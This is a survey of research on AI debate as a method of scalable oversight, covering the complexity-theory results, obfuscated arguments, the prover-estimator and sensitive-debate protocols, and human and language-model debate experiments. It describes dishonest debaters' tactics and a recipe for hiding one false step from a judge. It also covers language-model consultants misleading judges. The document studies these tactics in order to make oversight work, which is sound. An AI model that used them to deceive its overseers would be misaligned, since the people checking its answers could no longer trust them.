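A computation can be written as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. If the circuit has s gates, naming one takes log₂(s) bits. The judge reads the name, that gate's output and its two inputs, at most log₂(s) + 3 bits in total. That is 13 bits for 1,024 gates, about 23 for a million and about 43 for a trillion.

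For harder questions, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate and then argue about the judge's program. Alice writes out every gate of the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error, so the judge never has to run the program.

This leads to the main theorem, that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. Here O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the question's length n, and PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed advice added for each question length. So if an efficient debate can settle a question, it can do so while the judge reads very little.

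The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read, with up to a one in three chance of error, lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Proving that a problem requires even slightly more reading could be very hard. A problem in NP that required reading log(n) + 6 bits would require circuits with at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

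These figures measure only how much the judge reads. Alice still has to write out the whole computation, and the judge has to know how the circuit fits together. Even the smallest disputed step in an argument about economic policy may be hard to judge, unlike a gate, whose rule anyone can look up. These proofs again assume unlimited debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the savings hold with limited debaters and whether debates between real language models show them at all.

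### Debates that are too short

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a game in which perfect play can end in the wrong answer. Their world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one true feature at a time, for N rounds. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

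If no more than N features matter in a debate of N rounds, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, it can fail badly. Suppose a ten-round debate is about whether all 11 bolts on a bridge are sound, and they are. The honest debater shows ten sound bolts, while the opponent talks about the paint, which is irrelevant. If the judge initially thought each bolt was as likely to be faulty as sound, the judge ends up 50% confident that all 11 are sound. If the judge expected nine bolts in ten to be faulty, that confidence is only 10%. Perfect debaters foresee this and give the judge's final belief as their answer instead of the truth.

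Kovařík and Carey prove that in such cases the error can be as large as the scale allows, and that for some questions it averages one half. One such question is whether the number of sound bolts is odd, because a single unseen bolt can always reverse the answer. A judge who expects nearly every unseen bolt to be faulty will confidently change sides each time one turns out to be sound. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the opponent several turns to explain away.

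Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple test in which the debaters swap speaking order. If the judge's final belief is 30% in one order and 70% in the other, at least one of those beliefs is 20 percentage points or more from the truth.

These failures look less worrying if debaters can make general claims, which the model forbids. The honest debater could say that all 11 bolts are sound and challenge the opponent to name a faulty one, and the debate would end in one turn. The prime game is short for the same reason, since each of Alice's early counts covers hundreds of numbers. Kovařík and Carey themselves consider such claims critical to the success of debate. A more suspicious judge, like those in economists' models of disclosure, would also help by asking why the opponent hadn't shown a faulty bolt. The model is therefore most relevant to arguments that rest on many separate facts that no general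 claim can replace.

### Finding the winning strategy

All these results concern whether a winning strategy exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) examines whether debaters can find one when they don't know in advance how the judge decides. The debaters answer a stream of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers.

The paper also questions whether PSPACE is the right target. Even a very capable AI is still a computer and is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. It is more likely to surpass people by learning facts about the world that they don't know, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold seems to have done.

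In one example of how competition can go wrong, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The first debater gives an answer and one of two arguments for it. One argument leads the judge to the right verdict whatever the second debater replies, but with the other, the verdict depends on the reply.

Suppose we score the second debater by how many rounds it would lose in the worst case. A perfect opponent would beat it every time, so all its strategies score the same, including agreeing with everything. The first debater has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the second debater then agrees, the judge approves, and the first debater never has a reason to change. On average, at least 250 answers in 1,000 are wrong. If we instead count only the losses that the second debater could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes in this example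 falls to at most 1.5.

In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with this better scoring rule, while debaters who cooperate are wrong at most once.

This result counts against assuming that competition is always the best way to learn. But the examples were designed to make that point, and the cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the truth, so the result doesn't show that cooperation would work with a model we can't trust.

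The finding about mistaken judges is more troubling. If debaters must make d mistakes to learn the right answers from a perfect judge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k corrupted answers add little more than k mistakes once k is large. Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate because the debaters have only verdicts to learn from. This result holds even when the debaters cooperate.

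### Which assumptions the proofs supply

The proofs establish one of the four assumptions that debate needs, which is that the debater defending the truth has an advantage. This holds for perfect players on every question in PSPACE. It also holds for an honest debater with limited computing power, as long as people could check the full working and the debater predicts their judgements well.

The proofs assume that the judge can recognise a true argument, although they reduce what the judge must get right to one number, gate or disputed sentence. They do not show whether training finds the best strategies.

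The proofs also assume that the question has a right answer. Every question in P, NP or PSPACE has one by definition. The version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for chance lets raters disagree about individual steps, but the procedure as a whole must still give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time.

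## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the prime game, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because he could count the primes himself. Real debaters have limited time and ability, so they may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem in experiments with human debaters that began in 2019.

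### Debates about physics

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training an AI to hiring a physicist. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. The researchers wanted rules that would let a layperson reward correct answers, and they tested the rules on people before using them to train models.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. They need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. An honest debater defended the correct answer, and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because debate needs honesty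 to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that.

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters. The online workers who judged them rushed through the transcripts, but even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could interact with the debaters were unreliable.

### Tactics and counter-rules

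Dishonest debaters often escaped by dodging questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question to take control of the debate. Dishonest debaters also split problems into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

The group added new rules as it found new tactics. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe them in a post from December 2020.

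| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a word means partway through | Cross-examination |
| Raising the same point forever so the debate never ends | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next claim |
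| Exaggerating how certain a claim is | The score depends on the accuracy of stated probabilities |

To see why exaggeration needs its own rule, suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the exaggerated estimate looks better. A score based on accuracy offsets this by heavily penalizing the exaggeration in the other 2%.

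Cross-examination deals with ambiguity. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make water spill over. An increase in the total displacement would, but the total doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning defended the step under attack, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

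With AI debaters, the solution is to save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would defend that step. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

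Because nobody can save a copy of a person, human debaters could instead go back to where an unclear phrase first appeared and replay the debate with its meaning fixed when an answer surprised the opponent. In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is probably much larger.

### One false step in a hundred

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to the details of an argument, but this doesn't help if the argument is false and nobody knows which detail is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated, and they found no rule that fixes the problem.

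Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a hundred plausible steps. The conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he worked out the right answer by a different method, which he can't explain to the judge. The judge has time to check only one step.

Bob has to choose a step at random. He finds the false step in one debate out of a hundred, and Alice wins the other 99.

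The judge can't solve this by believing Bob, because in another debate, where all of Alice's hundred steps are true, a dishonest Bob can also say that there is a mistake somewhere but that he can't find it. If the judge initially considers the two situations equally likely, seeing one sound step raises the probability that Alice is right from 50% to only 50.25%. Accepting every argument until someone finds a flaw will therefore reward false arguments, but the judge would punish true ones by rejecting everything that might contain a flaw.

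If one step in a hundred-step argument is false, the judge would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance of finding it. That may be feasible, but an argument this short doesn't need a debate, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate the judge could check every line. Debate is meant for arguments far too long to check this way.

The example counts against the truth advantage. The debaters are equally able and both know that the conclusion is false, yet the one defending it nearly always wins. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but in this example Alice can produce the argument easily, while refuting it may take more computation than either debater has. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem only by making Alice write out a complete argument that people could check.

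### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can defend a false answer. The debater finds a related claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The debater then defends each of these two statements in the same way.

In formal logic, the recipe produces an argument with exactly one hidden error. Suppose F is false and A is as likely to be true as not. Alice asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. Splitting each statement again gives four, of which one is false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and still only one is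 false.

Another example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Bob can use a quick test to show that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if Bob could tell which for every X, he could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a related defence, in which Bob challenges Alice to solve similar problems whose answers he has planted. For instance, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the result. If she can't, the judge has no reason to trust what she says about the factors of RSA-2048. This defence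 works for only some problems.

Correct and flawed arguments about physics are harder to tell apart. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they do, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the mistake in an argument that one pipe squirts further, which used Bernoulli's principle relating a fluid's speed to its pressure. A judge might well prefer the perpetual motion argument, but would then be weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

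Barnes and Christiano came to believe that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest arguments also grew long. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half written, and an error in any of many claims could invalidate the whole argument. In the smallest claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for a layperson.

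Honest experts have this difficulty because much of what they know comes from experience. After solving hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem will be clean and another messy. That experience can justify the physicist's confidence without providing anything to show a judge. An AI model that has learned from huge amounts of data could be in the same position. Its own reasoning might be short, but a version that a person could follow might be too long for the model to check for errors.

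This evidence shows that the problem can arise, but not how often. The group was looking for ways to break debate, and nobody systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Amplification has a similar weakness. A model can split a question into subquestions it doesn't know how to answer, and the person combining the answers can't always tell that the split is bad without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

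Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would take many errors to overturn.

### Betting on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) builds on the second possibility. Bob only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false step.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
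2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the original question. Alice gains points if it differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
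5. Alice picks one subclaim and the process repeats. In the last round, a person's judgement of the subclaim replaces Bob's new estimate.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first estimate.

In the false argument with a hundred steps, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so each step has a 99% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 points if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Because she doesn't know where the error is, she picks a true step 99 times out of 100, and her average gain is zero.

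The proof generalises this with an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability, which means that no test within a given computing budget can tell two things apart. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, not the truth itself. If Alice had a method for spotting claims on which Bob was predictably too confident, Bob could run the same method and correct himself.

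The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with one who considers every combination of answers equally likely, and corrects him whenever one of Alice's methods would expose him. A limited number of corrections is enough, but they use the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The proof therefore doesn't provide a way to build Bob, and training would have to find him. The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in a round. The bound contains a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to spread the hundred steps over many rounds.

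### The stability condition

The protocol has trouble when Alice is honest and her argument has a hundred true steps. Bob can say that one unknown step is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice gains very little by challenging him on any one of them.

The theorem rules out such arguments by requiring stability. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

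In the hundred-step argument, each step can have a 1% chance of being false while the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 100. If 60 of 90 studies support a drug, at least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for the claim that most studies support it to be false. If a random 15 are wrong, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim is certainly false, so ρ is only 4.

The main theorem has two parts, for debates with d levels of splitting.

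- **Honest Alice.** If she can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is ρ-stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest Alice.** For any strategy she uses, some Bob with limited extra computing power can keep her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided she commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The theorem's two conditions, stability and Alice's ability to answer, are demanding. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600.

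The guarantee against dishonesty doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol is still safe when Alice's argument is unstable. But in that case it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. It protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is a long chain of reasoning.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 version corrects both the definition and the theorem.

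### Picking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) covers the same stable problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

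Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If most of the papers actually don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If they play ten times, he has about a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If Alice instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, Bob wins by pointing out that a single error would reverse the majority.

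With more levels, the chances at each level multiply together. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, Bob catches a false claim in at least one debate out of 64 on average, and he has a 90% chance of catching one within about 150 debates. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging almost a million claims.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This is a stronger guarantee than a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what Alice does. It also applies to every question, while the guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that these properties should make training easier, but it reports no training runs.

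The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. In a single round with a hundred independent steps, all of which must hold, a judge needs at least 80 checks to be right 90% of the time. To get around this limit, a protocol would have to use something about how people reach their judgements, or find a way for Bob to exploit the limits of Alice's abilities.

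### How many real questions are stable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expects arguments to be stable when their conclusions combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. The paper suggests handling them separately, by writing them in a form that a computer can check.

This is a sensible division, but a question's subject doesn't determine whether the question is stable. Claims about a majority of studies are stable only if the majority is large. The table applies the formula from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* to several arguments.

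| Argument | ρ | Chance of catching a lie, one level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies agree | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 60% of studies agree | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 216 |
| 55% of studies agree | 11 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,331 |
| All of 100 steps must hold | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Debate is thus cheapest where the evidence is lopsided, and people may need the least help there.

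Many practical claims can also be false because of a single error. One bug can break a program, and a plan may fail if any part of it does. But Alice only has to find one stable way of splitting the question, and sometimes she can create one. For a program, she could supply so many tests that the case for it doesn't depend on any single test. It is harder to see how she could do this for a physics problem. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published were long chains of reasoning, and they believe that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to verify.

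Defenders of the stability condition reply, much as Chen and colleagues did about robust tasks, that we should distrust any argument that depends on dozens of uncertain human judgements all being right. But sometimes the only argument for a true conclusion has this form, and then debate can't show that the conclusion is true. Neither of the two papers on stable debate estimates how common such cases are.

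### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages that often ran to several thousand words. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

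Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

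Guan and Hou's results don't establish their conclusion that there is a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. The prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment is little evidence of what would happen if a model did learn to play the game. Small models that can't split a question sensibly would fail under almost any rules. Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among the study's limitations.

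They also didn't measure obfuscation, and their debates were too short for long chains of dependent claims. A better test would need questions on which a dishonest debater can hide an error from an equally able opponent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, asks researchers to build a dataset of such questions in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda.

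## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

The judges of the physics debates had only the debaters' words to go on. In other experiments, debaters can also show the judge small pieces of evidence that they can't fake, such as a pixel of an image or a sentence from a story. The judge never sees the whole image or, in most of the studies, the whole story. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a practical reason for this hidden-information design. Researchers want to know whether a layperson helped by AI can match an expert, but repeatable tests of that are hard to devise. So a person who hasn't read the story serves as a convenient substitute for a layperson. Most of the results date from 2018 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones.

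### Pixels from a hidden digit

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2018, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. A player won if the judge then rated their digit as the more likely of the two. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and keep the best result.

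The liar had to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed. Without that commitment, when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. An honest player who knows that the opponent is claiming a 9 can look for pixels that rule out a 9, but otherwise has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels.

Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The players could reveal only the bright pixels that made up the digit, so the honest player couldn't show the dark gap where an 8 would have another stroke. Ought's participants had a similar problem when no quotation could show that something was missing from a review.

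The players searched through possible moves with full access to the judge's network. They used no language and were not trained. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so the result doesn't show that two opponents choose better evidence than one helper would.

A 2026 follow-up added a comparison with consultancy, in which one player picks all the evidence. It used six sets of images, and the judge, again trained on random squares, saw 4 of the 36 squares in each image. As consultants got better at winning the judge's approval, their answers became less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the images. Debaters' accuracy stayed roughly level, and with the strongest players debate beat consultancy on all six sets. But debate never beat averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of squares, which needs no players, by more than 3 points.

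Debate's advantage largely disappeared when the judge learned from the kind of evidence each method produced. On handwritten digits, consultants then gave the right answer 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best form of debate. With these images, the opponent mainly stopped the other player from exploiting the judge's mistakes, so an opponent added little once the judge had learned to allow for biased selection of evidence.

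### Stories the judge has no time to read

Experiments with language mostly use QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two debaters who have read the text each defend one answer.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned 10 cents when a judge accepted their argument for a right answer and 50 cents when a judge accepted one for a wrong answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story,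 some also saw both writers' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

Quotations made workers more accurate, but adding arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. Workers were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72% to 74% with quotations added, and 68% to 72% with arguments added as well, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

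Neither argument in this experiment was a response to the other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that only bounty hunters would care about this. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and that the ship says its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

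The judges were the best 16 of 32 candidates and had five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the opening arguments added, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. They were wrong about 17% of the time without the arguments and 20% or a little more with them, and they abstained on the remaining questions. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave wrong answers about equally often with and without the arguments.

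### Longer debates between skilled people

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several features at once. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judges never saw the story, and nearly all of them began by giving each answer a probability close to 50%. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

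The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For an undecided judge, another round was worth the penalty only if it was likely to add about two percentage points of confidence in the right answer. The penalty discouraged judges from asking for the story piece by piece.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy several months after the debates had started, when the group of participants had partly changed.

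A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges of debates did better, averaging −0.89. Judges of consultancies, who took longer and were too often confident in a wrong answer, averaged −1.24.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, who had no opponent to quote it. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence, which was the most common problem. In another 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

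Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They list several ways their debates differed from the physics debates, including that their debaters could support claims with quotations.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

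### Language models as debaters

Language models soon did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for both debaters and for the consultant. It wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a copy that hadn't read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters had 150 words for each argument and consultants had 300, so the judge had the same amount to read either way. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

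In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgements on 47 questions. Language models that hadn't seen the story also served as judges. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in the 2023 and 2024 experiments.

| Experts | Judges | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
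| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other figures for human judges. A model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Debate therefore recovered about 60% of the accuracy that model judges lost by not reading the story.

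People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the debates remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the truth advantage grows or shrinks as debaters become more skilled. They created 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models by changing how many drafts each could write or revise. They measured how persuasive each debater was in a tournament judged by a model. Then they had each debater argue against a copy of itself and measured how often the judge was right.

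The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. The debaters selected drafts only for their likely effect on the judge, and nobody told them which arguments were true. The pattern held with three different models as judges. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated.

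This is the most encouraging result of the series, because debate depends on the hope that training models to win will also make them more truthful. However, the more persuasive debaters were partly better at quoting. They used more and longer genuine quotations, while the weaker ones more often used fakes. Khan and colleagues also point out that all the models had been through RLHF and tended towards honesty, so the result may not hold for models that are good at deceiving. The human debaters of 2023 were much better liars than GPT-4, and judges still did slightly better with them (84% against 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

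With consultants, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. This is largely because the consultant is wrong half the time, so always believing it makes the judge wrong half the time too. *Empirical Progress on Debate* adds that the model judge was far too easy to exploit, because it believed consultants about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) again found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But persuasive consultants don't always mislead the judge. In the same paper, stronger consultants also led to more accurate verdicts when each expert spoke only once.

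### Why the later experiments succeeded

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found an effect and Parrish and colleagues didn't. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't look at the story.

The later experiments give little support to the first two. In Khan and colleagues' test, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript. GPT-4 Turbo did not judge better after more rounds, and weaker model judges got markedly worse after the second. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that one-turn and two-turn debates led to equally accurate verdicts. A second round may matter more for people, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in the 2023 debates came after only one round. But a round of rebuttals did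 not help the people in Parrish and colleagues' earlier experiment.

Better debaters explain part of the change. GPT-4 debated poorly in 2023, and the optimised GPT-4 Turbo did well in 2024. But the newer model and the 16 drafts can't account for all of the difference, because people judged at least 86% of debates correctly in Khan and colleagues' earliest trial, which used GPT-4 without the drafts. The prompts may also have mattered, and so may the fixed three rounds, which prevented judges from stopping too soon.

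Hiding the story probably made the largest difference, because it lowered the accuracy that debate had to beat. In the two-turn experiment, judges in the comparison group had five minutes with the story and both sides' quotations, and were right about 75% of the time. Judges in Khan and colleagues' comparison group had only the question and were right 60% of the time, while judges who read a debate also saw some of the story's text.

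The early failures and the later successes are compatible. Quotations also helped judges in 2022, but Parrish and colleagues included them in the baseline, whereas Khan and colleagues counted them as part of debate.

### Evidence or conflict

The judge doesn't have to take a verified quotation on trust. These studies might therefore show that checkable evidence is valuable but reveal little about the value of having debaters argue.

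Khan and colleagues tested this by giving a GPT-4 Turbo judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments helped the side that was wrong. Human judges seem to have noticed that the quotations were more useful, as 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them.

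Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. Irving and colleagues had made the same point in 2018. Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

But checkable evidence can't be the whole explanation, because consultants' quotations were just as genuine. The human consultants in 2023 revealed more of the story than debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate. It also matters which passages the judge sees. The remark about the alien ship's displeased masters was a real quotation, but it fitted both answers. A second quotation, chosen by someone with a reason to look for it, showed what the masters wanted.

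Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because half the time nobody defends the right answer. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, and overall accuracy was 74%. If there were about equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have been right nearly 90% of the time with honest ones, which is at least as good as debate. The opponent seems to protect the judge from a dishonest expert but add little when the expert is honest.

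A fairer comparison would give the judge two opposing cases that don't respond to each other. The workers in the 2022 experiment who saw both writers' quotations but no arguments were in roughly this position and were the most accurate group. Together with Khan and colleagues' test, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from having two people with opposite aims choose the evidence, and little from their arguing about it. Choosing evidence this way is still a kind of contest, but a much more limited one than the long exchanges Irving and colleagues had in mind.

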